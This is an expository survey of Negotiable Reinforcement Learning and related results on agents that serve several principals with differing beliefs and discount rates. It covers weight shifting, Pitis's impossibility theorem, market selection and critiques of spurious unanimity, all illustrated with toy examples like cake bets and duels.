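Desai and colleagues tested an NRL agent on a modified version of FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid of ice one square at a time to reach a goal. They marked some squares as goal 1 and others as goal 2. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move works as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that a move fails 20 per cent of the time, sending the agent to a different neighbouring square. The agent always knows where it is, so only the coin is hidden from it.

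They solved the mixture with point-based value iteration, which calculates the value of acting well for only a sample of belief states, in this case 331. They then placed the agent in two worlds, one without slips and one with them.

In the world without slips, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves in a row had worked. Principal 1's model gave each move a probability of 1 of working, while Principal 2's gave it 0.8, so each success multiplied the odds in Principal 1's favour by 1.25, and all eight together multiplied them by about six. Desai and colleagues do not report the starting weights, but equal weights would have become 0.86 for Principal 1 and 0.14 for Principal 2.

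In the slippery world, the first move failed. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight dropped to 0 and the agent headed for goal 2. If Principal 1 had given slips a 1 per cent chance, the failed move would have cut its odds to a twentieth of their previous value, and fifteen successful moves would have more than restored them.

Desai and colleagues also tested whether the losing principal would be tempted to end the agreement. From each position on the two routes, they ran 100 simulations in the losing principal's own model, starting with the agent's weights at that point, and averaged the reward. In the world without slips, Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. In the slippery world, Principal 1 lost hope of reaching goal 1 after the first move. Principal 2's case is more worrying for anyone who has to maintain such an agreement,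 because Principal 2 lost weight with every move but, by its own beliefs, had little reason to complain until the agent turned.

The test is very small, with one pair of models and a single route described for each world. It confirms that a standard solver produces the predicted turn in a toy problem. The theorem doesn't depend on this result, and the test gives no evidence about how well the method works on larger problems or with real people's beliefs.

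The referees made similar criticisms in their reports, published by NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper. One referee wanted a test in which the agent could not see the state, since the theory is about POMDPs. Two doubted that principals could state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work. One objected to the words "reinforcement learning" because the agent knows both models in advance and calculates its actions from them instead of learning from rewards.

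An agent that learns only from rewards can learn which actions yield high reward for each principal, but it cannot update the weights unless it is also told how probable each principal considered the agent's observations. A learning version of NRL would therefore need both a reward function and a predictive model from each principal.

### Work since 2018

Few researchers have built directly on NRL. Critch told Filan in December 2020 that individuals had taken an interest but that no whole research group had. Related work since then mostly changes one part of the problem.

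In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption that the agent already knows the utility functions. Their robot serves several people whose preferences may differ widely. Before it acts, it watches them do some work for themselves. If that work earns them a large enough share of the total reward, it reveals what they want. The robot then maximises the sum of their payoffs, so the weights do not shift.

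Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2021), considered principals who keep acting after the launch. In his example, one principal wants tea and the other wants coffee. A machine makes one of each at every step, and it can switch permanently to making two teas or two coffees. If the principals share their beliefs and their weights are unequal, the machine should switch at once to the drink preferred by the principal with more weight.

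But suppose the tea drinker may later find a diamond, which is worthless to her and worth 1,000 to the coffee drinker. She would trade it for control of the machine, provided the machine could still make tea. If it had already switched to coffee for good, she would have no reason to trade, and the coffee drinker would not get the diamond. Turner proposes rewarding the machine for staying able to serve each principal, which he describes as a first attempt after fewer than 20 hours of thought. An NRL agent already has some reason to keep its options open when an observation might shift its weights, but it ignores deals the principals might later make with each other.

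In *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025) study nearly the same mathematical object for a different purpose. They consider a set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different probabilities and rewards, as might happen when experts disagree about how to model a problem. Their goal is one policy whose worst result across all the models is as good as possible. They show that this set can be treated as a single POMDP with many possible initial beliefs. In NRL's terms, this means that nobody knows how the hidden coin is weighted.

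For the cake, this worst-case rule also selects the bet on the colour, because 27 is the most that both owners can expect at once. However, the rule requires comparing Alice's 27 with Bob's, so unlike Pareto optimality, it needs a common scale for their utilities.

Pitis objects to basing the choice on each principal's own beliefs when the agent is better informed than they are. If the robot knew that half of the baker's cakes were red, the bet on the colour would amount to tossing a coin for the whole cake, which is worth 15 to each owner instead of 20. Pitis concludes that the principals should try to bring their beliefs together.

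Critch's position is similar. He told Filan that he doesn't regard the theorem as a guide to how people should act. He cares about Pareto optimality because it makes agreement more likely. If the principals could improve a plan for one side without making the other worse off but fail to do so, that side may find the plan worse than going it alone and walk away needlessly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch then worked, announced the 2017 result in *New paper*, which applies this reasoning to AI developers. They have very different beliefs about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, and a policy that accounts for those differences might persuade them to cooperate instead of racing.

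The drawback is that people lose out under such a policy when their beliefs are wrong. Critch thought the paper was unlikely to do harm, but if it did, he expected the victims to be people who had signed up because their mistaken beliefs made the plan look good. A NeurIPS referee doubted that people would sign up at all, since they often prefer a fair result to a Pareto optimal one. Critch hoped that others would design ways for the principals to share what they know, so that they all start with the same information.

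## Discount rates, prediction and the long-run fate of each principal

Even principals who agree about all the facts may need weights that change over time, because they may discount the future at different rates. Pitis worked out what goes wrong with a fixed weighted sum in this case and how to repair it.

### The plan that always starts tomorrow

In his example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, while a day of work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose Alice cares only about play, Bob cares only about work, and the two have equal weights.

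| Plan | Value to Alice | Value to Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if the agent adds up the values again the next morning, it gets the same four totals, so it plays again. This repeats every day, so the agent always plays, which is the worst plan in the table.

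The plan was good because it gave each owner the days they valued most. Tossing a coin every morning would also be worth 0.50 to Alice, but only 1.50 to Bob. The problem arises when the agent replans. On the first day, it valued playing on day two at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. On day two, it values them at 0.5 and 0.3, so its preference has reversed although nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call this time inconsistency.

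Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, studied people with different discount factors who must all consume the same thing at each date. They proved that any Pareto efficient way of combining these people's utilities is time-inconsistent unless one person dictates the result. Adding up utilities also produces a bias towards the present. For two people with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, a unit of reward is worth 1 on average today, 0.7 tomorrow and 0.53 the day after. Delaying the reward from today to tomorrow therefore reduces its average value by 30 per cent, but delaying it from tomorrow to the day after reduces it by only 24 per cent. In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, three quarters of the people who chose on behalf of a group showed such a bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time.

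This result applies to groups that reapply the same rule at every date. A group can keep to its plans if its rule can change over time, and Pitis's repair lets the rule change.

### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Pitis starts from four axioms. Two of them, expected utility and Pareto indifference, are Harsanyi's premises. The other two are new:

- **Dynamic consistency.** Today's preferences about what to do tomorrow are the same as tomorrow's preferences. This applies to both the principals and the group.
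- **Technical conditions.** The rule must work for every possible combination of individual preferences, and each principal's preferences must be able to affect the result, so no weight is zero.

He proves that no group preference satisfies all four if there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two.

The proof calculates the group's value for a plan in two ways. Expected utility and dynamic consistency imply that each principal's value for a plan is today's reward plus γ_i times the value of what follows, where γ_i is the principal's discount factor. The same holds for the group with some factor γ_G. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the group's value is also a weighted sum of the principals' values, with the same weights in every state.

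Take two plans that begin with the same action and then follow different policies. Let D_A and D_B be the differences between those policies in value to Alice and to Bob, measured from tomorrow. Today's rewards are the same under both plans, so they cancel. If we apply the weights first and then each owner's discount factor, the difference in value to the group today is

w_A γ_A D_A + w_B γ_B D_B

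If we apply the group's discount factor first and then the weights, it is

γ_G (w_A D_A + w_B D_B)

The two expressions must be equal for every pair of plans. We can mix two policies so that Alice is indifferent between the mixture and a third policy while Bob still has a preference. Then D_A = 0, and the equation gives γ_G = γ_B. A different mixture makes Bob indifferent and gives γ_G = γ_A. So Alice and Bob must have the same discount factor, which contradicts the condition that the rule work for all preferences.

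If the discount factors are equal, the contradiction disappears and the ordinary weighted sum works. Pitis therefore asks, but does not answer, whether there is an objectively correct discount factor that an agent could apply on everyone's behalf, just as it might apply one set of probabilities.

### Weights that depend on the past

The axioms compare prospects without regard to how the agent reached them. Pitis drops this assumption and lets the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor.

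In the example, Alice's weight falls from 1 to 0.5 after the first day and Bob's from 1 to 0.9. Play is now worth 0.25 and work 0.27, so the agent works as planned. After ten days Alice's weight is less than 0.3 per cent of Bob's, and the agent never plays again.

The group's reward for a day of play now depends on how many days have passed, although each owner's own reward depends only on the present state and action. To handle this, the agent could store its whole history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Pitis instead adds one number y_i to the state for each objective, starts it at 1 and updates it at every step:

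y_i ← y_i · γ_i / γ_G

The agent weights objective i by w_i y_i, and the enlarged problem is again an ordinary MDP. If the discount factors are constant, tracking the elapsed time would be enough, because every y_i can be calculated from it. Pitis's method also covers discount factors that vary with the state and action.

The axioms determine only the ratio of the weights, so the designer has to choose γ_G. It could be the highest individual factor, 0.9 here, or be chosen so that the weights always add up to 1. The agent's plan is the same either way, because changing γ_G rescales all the weights together. But the choice affects comparisons between the utilities of different generations, so Pitis treats it as an ethical question beyond the scope of his theorem.

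### How long the first plan should bind

An agent that never departs from its original plan serves the preferences its principals had at launch, even if they or their successors later want something else. One could instead give every generation's preferences a positive weight. However, with infinitely many generations and bounded utilities, the later weights must become so small that some finite number of early generations effectively determine all the agent's choices.

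Pitis proposes two compromises. In the first, the agent commits to a plan for N steps and then resets the weights. If N is large enough, the first decision-maker loses little. For example, playing once and then working for 30 days is worth about 3.09 today, whatever happens afterwards, while always working is worth 3.00.

The second, which he calls historical discounting, lets old plans fade gradually. The agent mixes the inherited weights with the weights w_i that the present generation would choose:

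y_i ← η · y_i · γ_i / γ_G + (1 − η) · w_i

Here y_i is the full weight on objective i. The agent follows its first plan forever when η = 1 and replans at every step when η = 0.

Pitis calculated the effect for an agent whose principals' preferences shift over the first ten steps from play at any time to occasional play, which has a reward of 0.5 only if there has been no recent play. The last column gives the value of the resulting behaviour under the preferences of the first step.

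| η | What the agent does | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every tenth step | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every tenth step | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every tenth step | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every tenth step | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

At η = 0.98, the first generation gives up only 0.002, and later generations occasionally get the play they want. The loss is small because the first generation hardly values anything more than 50 steps away. These figures come from one small problem and depend on an assumed value of γ_G.

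Historical discounting is less attractive when the principals have made a bargain. Bob let Alice have the first day in return for the later ones. If the agent moves the weights back towards their starting values, it gives Alice back some of what she traded away.

### One formula for both kinds of drift

Pitis assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, while in NRL the weights shift because the principals' priors differ. We can combine the two. Suppose each principal's utility is a discounted total of rewards, calculated with its own discount factor and its own prior. After a history h of t steps, a Pareto optimal policy gives principal i's future rewards a weight proportional to

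w_i · γ_iᵗ · L_i(h)

As before, L_i(h) is the probability that principal i's prior gave to the observations, given the agent's actions. The agent chooses the action that maximises the weighted sum of the principals' expected rewards from now on, with each principal discounting rewards from the present.

Critch's result already covers discounted totals, because it doesn't require utilities to be sums over time. In his utility functions, every reward is discounted from the launch, so the factor γ_iᵗ is implicit. It becomes explicit when rewards are discounted from the present instead.

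Discounting moves weight towards the more patient principal on a schedule that everyone can calculate in advance. Weight also moves towards whichever principal gave the observations a higher probability, but nobody knows beforehand which one that will be. The two effects can reinforce each other or cancel out.

### The same condition in a market

Economists reached the same expression by studying trade. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, consider traders who live for ever and share a limited supply of one good at each date. Each trader has their own beliefs, discount factor and utility function. If an allocation is Pareto optimal, the following product is the same for all traders, after every history:

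w_i · γ_iᵗ · P_i(history) · u_i′(c_i)

The first three factors are the weight from our formula, and the last is the trader's marginal utility, the gain from consuming slightly more than c_i. The products must be equal across traders, because otherwise moving a little of the good to the trader with the larger product would raise the weighted sum of utilities. So if a trader's weight falls relative to the others', its marginal utility must rise relative to theirs, which usually means it consumes less.

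This model has no shared agent. It describes complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible event, because competitive trading in them produces a Pareto optimal allocation. The traders' initial wealth determines the starting weights.

The match is exact if utility is the logarithm of consumption. Marginal utility is then 1/c_i, so each trader's consumption is proportional to their weight. Such a trader also saves a fixed fraction of their wealth and divides those savings among bets in proportion to the probability they assign to each outcome.

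Suppose Alice and Bob are such traders and bet every day on a coin toss. Alice believes the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and Bob believes 50 per cent. They start with equal wealth and have the same discount factor. The price of a claim that pays 1 on heads is then the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs, 0.55. If the coin lands heads, Alice's share of the wealth rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.55, or about 0.545. If it lands tails, her share falls to 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.45, or about 0.444.

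An observer who starts out thinking that Alice's and Bob's theories are equally likely, and who updates by Bayes' rule, gets the same numbers. The traders' wealth shares equal the observer's probabilities for their theories, and the price equals the observer's probability of heads. Neither trader reasons this way, since each is sure of a single theory.

### The survival index

Economists in the 1960s argued that better forecasters would take money from worse ones until market prices reflected the best forecasts. Blume and Easley call this the market selection hypothesis. For events that repeat independently, they test it with a survival index for each trader:

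s_i = log γ_i − Σ_x p(x) log(p(x) / p_i(x))

Here p(x) is the true probability of outcome x, and p_i(x) is the probability trader i gives it. The sum is the relative entropy of the truth with respect to the trader's beliefs. It is zero if the beliefs are correct and positive otherwise, and it measures how quickly the trader loses weight by predicting badly.

The logarithm of the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's after t steps is

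log(w_A / w_B) + t(s_A − s_B) + chance fluctuations

The fluctuations average zero and grow more slowly than t, so any difference between the indices eventually outweighs them. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) showed that only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives in a Pareto optimal allocation. The consumption of every trader whose index is below the highest tends to zero with probability 1. Attitudes to risk don't affect survival, provided total supply stays within fixed bounds and marginal utility rises without limit as consumption falls to zero.

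If one trader has the highest index, and the total supply is constant, prices converge to that trader's beliefs, which may be wrong. (Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, a conference draft, write "minimal" in this corollary where they mean "maximal". The 2008 version has the right word.)

### A coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time

Suppose Alice is right about the coin. Every head multiplies the odds in her favour by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and every tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Starting from even odds, they reach about 7.5 to 1 after a typical run of 100 tosses with 60 heads, and about 23,600 to 1 after 500 tosses with 300 heads. Bob's relative entropy is only 0.0201 per toss, but the natural log of the odds grows by that amount on average with each toss.

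Luck matters a lot at first. If only 55 of the first 100 tosses are heads, the odds are still about even, whereas 65 heads make them 57 to 1. Bob has about an 18 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 tosses and about a 1 per cent chance after 500.

Bob doesn't expect to lose, because if he were right and the coin were fair, 100 typical tosses would put the odds at about 7.7 to 1 in his favour. Both owners can therefore welcome an arrangement that will almost certainly leave one of them with hardly any weight.

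A principal's patience can offset its less accurate predictions. If Alice's discount factor is 0.97 and Bob's is 0.99, discounting multiplies the odds in Bob's favour by about 1.02 per toss, which roughly cancels Alice's gain from predicting better. Her index is −0.0305 and his is −0.0302, so after 500 typical tosses the odds favour Bob by only 1.15 to 1.

Bob's index is slightly higher, so he will eventually hold nearly all the wealth, and the market price of heads will converge to his mistaken estimate of 0.5. But the difference is so small that its effect takes about half a million tosses to match that of a typical run of luck. If Bob's discount factor were about 0.9897, the indices would be equal and neither trader would vanish. Each would repeatedly hold nearly all the wealth, and the price would keep moving between 0.5 and 0.6.

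Bob would eventually do much better if he learned from the tosses. Suppose the owners again have the same discount factor, and Bob starts out thinking that every bias of the coin between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, Alice leads by 8.2 to 1, slightly more than before, but after 300 heads in 500 she leads by only 18 to 1, because Bob has learned that the coin favours heads. Her lead still grows without limit, roughly as the square root of the number of tosses, even though his forecasts converge to hers. Blume and Easley find a similar effect among traders who all learn the truth: those with more parameters to estimate vanish. Under an agent that follows the combined formula, a principal would likewise keep losing influence because it was uncertain at the start.

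*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) extends the analysis to learning algorithms. It measures a trader's regret, which is how far the growth of its log wealth falls short of that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. A trader survives only if its regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. An algorithm that guarantees regret growing no faster than the logarithm of time is normally considered good, but it still vanishes when it competes with a Bayesian who considers finitely many models, including the true one.

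Bayesians are also fragile when their priors exclude the true model. Even if the prior includes a close approximation, the Bayesian vanishes in competition with the same algorithm. Small random errors in updating have the same effect. This is a concern for shared agents because few principals could state a prior that includes the exact truth.

Easley and colleagues suggest never letting the weight on any model fall too close to zero, so that the model can regain weight if the world changes. A designer could protect principals in the same way by setting a minimum weight for each. But the policy would then generally not be ex ante Pareto optimal, because the minimum would cancel part of a bet that both sides wanted.

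### Where the parallel stops

When markets are incomplete, selection can favour a trader whose beliefs are wrong. Blume and Easley construct a market with a single asset and two buyers. One correctly expects the asset to return 2 for every unit invested, while the other wrongly expects 3 and therefore saves more. The realist's share of their joint wealth at date t is 1/(1 + 1.5^(t−1)), which falls from a half at date 1 to under 2 per cent at date 11. The realist would like to bet against the optimist's forecast, but the market offers no way to do it. In a more complicated version of the example, adding assets that allow such bets reverses the result, and the optimist's share shrinks towards zero.

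A shared agent with a restricted choice of policies is in a similar position. The combined formula assumes that the agent can choose its action separately after every history. If a robot cannot remember the coin tosses, it cannot shift weight according to which owner predicted them. Its best policy may still maximise a weighted sum of the owners' initial expectations, but the weights on their future rewards need not follow the formula. The owners might also rule out some bets on purpose. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a standard for judging such restrictions.

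Another difference is that traders each consume their own share, while many of a shared agent's choices affect everyone. The review *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* treats the two cases separately. When the robot must either work or play, the owners can't divide the choice between them, so a small shift in weight can reverse the decision. But if both owners want a clean floor, the robot will clean it whatever their weights are, and Bob is no worse off for having a low weight.

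Even when there is something to divide, the effect of a low weight depends on the utility functions. Suppose the robot also cuts a cake for Alice and Bob every day. With the utilities we have used throughout, it splits the cake until one owner's weight is more than twice the other's, then gives that owner all of it. If the owners have equal discount factors and Bob keeps predicting 50 per cent, Alice's weight typically exceeds twice Bob's after about 35 tosses. Bob then stops getting cake, although a trader with logarithmic utility and the same weight would still have a third of the total.

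Other utility functions protect the owner with the low weight. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, give an example in which the worse forecaster's share of consumption approaches one half. We can see why with the utility function −e^(−c), whose marginal utility is e^(−c). Setting the two weighted marginal utilities equal gives

c_A − c_B = log(Alice's weight / Bob's weight)

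After 500 typical tosses the odds are 23,600 to 1, but the difference in consumption is only about ten units. If there are 1,000 units to divide, Bob still gets 495. If the supply grows by a fixed percentage at each step, it grows faster than the difference, so Bob's share tends to a half even though his weight tends to zero. With a fixed supply of 20 units, he would typically get nothing after about 1,000 tosses.

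Kogan and colleagues prove that the worse forecaster does vanish if either the total supply or relative risk aversion is bounded. Relative risk aversion measures how sharply marginal utility falls when consumption rises by 1 per cent. With the utility function above, it increases in proportion to consumption, so people become more cautious about proportional losses as they get richer. In another of their examples, where the economy grows steadily and one trader has a constant bias, the biased trader survives if relative risk aversion rises with consumption, however slowly.

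## Agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs

An NRL agent makes every bet that all its principals want, even if it is certain that one of them will regret it. Pareto optimality requires this because each principal judges the bet beforehand by its own prior. Several economists and philosophers doubt that unanimous preference is a good reason to act when it depends on beliefs that cannot all be true.

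### The duel

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, although either can still back down. Each man assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling the duel off and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win, so his expected utility from fighting is at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, and both men prefer to fight.

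Suppose a shared agent decides whether the duel goes ahead. An NRL agent evaluates the duel for each man using that man's own beliefs. The duel scores 0.10 for any weights that add up to 1, and calling it off scores 0, so the agent holds the duel. Shifting weights don't affect this decision, because the agent makes it before observing anything.

An agent that averages the men's beliefs gives each an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 0.5 − 2.5 = −2 to each man, so the agent forbids the duel however it weights their utilities. With equal weights, it could forbid the duel without estimating who will win, because one man wins and the other dies, and their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins.

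The bet on the cake's colour has the same structure. It yields a total utility of 30 whether the cake is red or green, while the even split yields 40. Anyone who accepts the bet but not the duel needs another reason to distinguish them, such as the size of the loss.

Gilboa and colleagues argue that society should not use the men's agreement to justify the duel, but they do not argue that the duel should not take place.

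### Agreeing for opposite reasons

The duellists agree to fight only because they disagree about who will win and who should win. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997). In his example, an international organisation offers to build a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour, provided the people of the poor country agree. Some want the bridge because they dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The rest love the old way of life but also want the bridge, because they expect it to bring only a little extra convenience.

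Mongin argues that an outside observer needs reasons for ranking one option above another, and that a bare preference is not a reason. The observer must therefore look at people's reasons for their preferences. Here those reasons contradict each other, and the Pareto principle offers no way to choose between them. Mongin concludes that the agreement supports neither building the bridge nor leaving it unbuilt.

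Such spurious unanimity is common. Mongin shows that if two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders and their probabilities differ at all, there are infinitely many cases of it, provided events can be divided finely enough. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which people agree spuriously even on a voting rule. Supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two thirds of the voters are on their side, so both groups are happy to adopt a two-thirds rule.

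Blume and colleagues show that such agreement can mean little. In their example, a town of N equal groups is deciding whether to renovate its shopping mall. Each group is sure that the renovation will benefit it and harm everyone else, so the whole town is in favour, although everyone knows that only one of the N groups will gain.

It matters whether people disagree about facts or only about tastes. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) compares two trades that look identical in an economic model. In the first, two people each have an apple and a banana. One values an apple as much as two bananas, the other values a banana as much as two apples, and they swap. In the second, two investors each own an asset that will pay a dollar in a year. One thinks the stock market has a two-thirds chance of rising by more than 10 per cent, and the other thinks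 the chance is one third. They agree that the more optimistic investor will get both dollars if the market rises that much and the other will get both if it doesn't. The fruit trade gives both people what they like best, but the asset trade will leave one investor with nothing, and no shared belief could have made both investors expect to gain from it.

Mongin extends his objection to cases where everyone agrees about the facts. Suppose everybody knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. Cynics like the first effect and dislike the second, and sentimentalists the reverse. Both groups support the bridge because each thinks the effect it likes outweighs the other. Mongin denies that their agreement carries weight here either. This is harder to accept, because nobody is mistaken and everyone gets what they want on balance. If he were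 right, his objection would also undermine Harsanyi's theorem, which applies the Pareto principle to people with shared beliefs.

### Why one belief and one utility function are not enough

Spurious unanimity also explains why economists failed to extend Harsanyi's theorem to people with different beliefs. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) studied rules that derive a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs, and its values only from their values. They proved that if the group must adopt any belief that all its members share, and its decisions must be Pareto optimal, then the rule for beliefs must be dictatorial.

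In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) assumed that the members and the group all satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms, which imply that each maximises expected utility with its own probabilities. He did not require the group to combine beliefs and values separately. If the members' beliefs and utilities differ enough, the group can satisfy the weak Pareto principle only by copying either one member's probabilities or one member's utilities, and it cannot satisfy the strong principle.

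We can see why with the cake. Suppose the robot has a single probability q that the cake is red, and maximises a weighted sum of the owners' utilities. Compare two policies:

- give Alice the cake if it is red, and otherwise throw it away
- give Alice the cake with probability p, using the robot's random number, and otherwise throw it away

Bob gets nothing either way, so he is indifferent. Alice prefers the first policy if p is below 0.9 and the second if p is above 0.9. If Alice has any weight, the robot must rank the policies as she does, so q must be 0.9. If Bob has any weight, q must be 0.1, by the same argument with the owners' roles reversed. Since q cannot be both 0.9 and 0.1, the robot must give one owner a weight of zero.

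NRL satisfies the Pareto principle and has no dictator, so it must violate another premise. In the mixture POMDP, the agent has one set of probabilities and one utility function, but its utility depends on whose model is true, which neither owner regards as part of the outcome. In terms of the cake alone, its utility depends on the cake's colour. With equal starting weights, the agent gives red a probability of one half and acts as though Alice getting the whole cake were worth 27 if the cake is red and 3 if it is green.

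The agent's objective depends on the colour, although neither owner cares about it. Economists call this a state-dependent utility, and Mongin's argument explicitly excludes it. With such a utility, an observer cannot infer the agent's beliefs from its choices, because other probabilities would lead to the same choices if we rescaled the utilities to match.

### Averaging beliefs and utilities separately

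According to Mongin, most writers on these theorems would rather weaken the Pareto principle than let the group violate the axioms of rational choice. Gilboa and colleagues apply the principle only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. If all the principals are indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. This restricted principle covers a policy that depends on the robot's random number but not one that depends on the colour of the cake.

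A group provably meets this restricted condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. The result for utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem. The result for beliefs is more surprising, because the condition does not cover cases where beliefs differ.

The proof starts with an event that every principal thinks has a probability of one half. Each principal is therefore indifferent between getting x if it happens and y if it doesn't, and the same bet with x and y swapped. The group must be indifferent too, so it gives the event a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues then show that the group's probability for any event depends only on the list of the principals' probabilities for it. Mixing two lists mixes the group's probabilities in the same proportions, and only a weighted average whose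 weights add up to 1 has this property.

A member can have one weight for beliefs and another for utilities, so a group could rely on its best forecaster without favouring that person's interests. In NRL, by contrast, a principal who predicts well also gains influence over what the agent values.

Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, derives specific weights for groups of three or more. His rule puts each member's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, adds them up and takes the plain average of the members' beliefs. It follows from six axioms, including one that requires the group to treat its members alike and one that prevents any member from imposing their beliefs on the group. If we apply this formula to Alice and Bob, their average probability of red is one half and half a cake is worth ⅔ to each. The split scores 4/3 and the bet scores 1, so the robot splits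 the cake even though both owners would rather bet.

Averaging is a poor way to combine beliefs that rest on private evidence. Mongin shows this with an urn of black and white balls. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks both how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them. If both drew white, each thinks the other probably drew black, so each answers 10 per cent, and the average is also 10 per cent. But an observer who knows the set-up can infer from these answers that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even. The observer should therefore reject the 10 per cent figure, even though both people agree on it.

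Another problem with averaging is that the result depends on whether beliefs are averaged before or after learning. In the kitchen example, Alice thinks the floor is dirty with 50 per cent probability and Bob with 20, so their average is 35. Updating that average on the picture of dirt by Bayes' rule gives 68 per cent. If the owners instead update separately, to 80 and 50 per cent, their average is 65.

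*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) proves that, given minimal Pareto and continuity conditions, a group that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule must combine its members' beliefs geometrically. With equal weights, this means taking the geometric mean of the owners' odds. Before the picture, the odds of a dirty floor are 1 for Alice and 0.25 for Bob, and their geometric mean is 0.5. Afterwards, the odds are 4 and 1, and their geometric mean is 2. The picture multiplies all the odds by four, so the group gets the same odds whether it averages first or updates first.

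A designer could instead average the priors once, at launch, and then update the result by Bayes' rule. The agent would still learn which principal predicts better. After the picture of dirt, the weight on Alice's beliefs would rise to 0.61, as in NRL, but the weight on her utility would stay the same.

### Improvements that are not bets

Another approach keeps each principal's own beliefs but adds a test. Gayer and colleagues discuss a proposal by Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler called no-betting Pareto dominance. A change counts as an improvement only if it meets two conditions: everyone it affects prefers it given their own beliefs, and some single belief would make all of them prefer it. Nobody has to hold this single belief, but its existence shows that the change could be good for everyone at once.

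The bet on the cake fails this test against the even split. If both owners gave red a probability of q, Alice would expect 30q and Bob 30(1 − q). She would prefer the bet to the split only if q were above ⅔, and he only if q were below ⅓. The duel also fails, since each man's chance of winning would have to be above 5/6.

The test still lets people share risks when they disagree. In one example, a start-up needs $1 million and will be worth $10 million if it succeeds. The founder puts the chance of success at 90 per cent and an investor puts it at 30 per cent. The investor pays the $1 million in return for half the profit, so he gains $4.5 million if the start-up succeeds and loses $1 million if it fails. The deal is worthwhile for him if the chance of success is above about 18 per cent. Both would accept it at a shared estimate of 50 per cent, so it passes the test.

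Gayer and colleagues also propose a stricter test, unanimity Pareto, under which each person must expect the change to make everyone better off. The same deal passes. But suppose the founder would also have to work 16 hours a day for three years. She may think this worthwhile because she puts the chance of success at 90 per cent, while the investor, who puts it at 30 per cent, thinks she is making a mistake. The deal still passes the no-betting test, because both would accept it if they shared her optimism, but it fails the stricter one.

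Neither test forbids the duel or the bet. The even split doesn't dominate the bet, because both owners prefer the bet. Each option therefore remains undominated, and the robot needs another way to choose. Whether the bet passes also depends on the alternative. If the robot would otherwise throw the cake away, the bet passes, because at q = ½ each owner expects 15 instead of nothing. Blume and colleagues add that the no-betting ranking can be intransitive.

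The economists Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed a test that does rank the options. It treats every weighted average of the principals' beliefs as reasonable, and ranks one option above another if the first yields a higher weighted sum of utilities under all of them. With equal weights on the principals' utilities, the test rejects the bet by 40 to 30 and the duel by 0 to −4, whichever belief is right. However, it requires a common scale for the principals' utilities, which the two Pareto tests do not.

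### Principals with several priors

Disagreement may be less of an obstacle if principals are unsure of their own probabilities. Suppose each has a set of priors and considers one option at least as good as another only if that holds under every prior in the set. Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that a group can then satisfy the Pareto principle and give every member some weight only if at least one prior belongs to all their sets. If Alice thought the probability of red was between 0.4 and 0.95, and Bob thought it was between 0.05 and 0.6, the group could use probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6.

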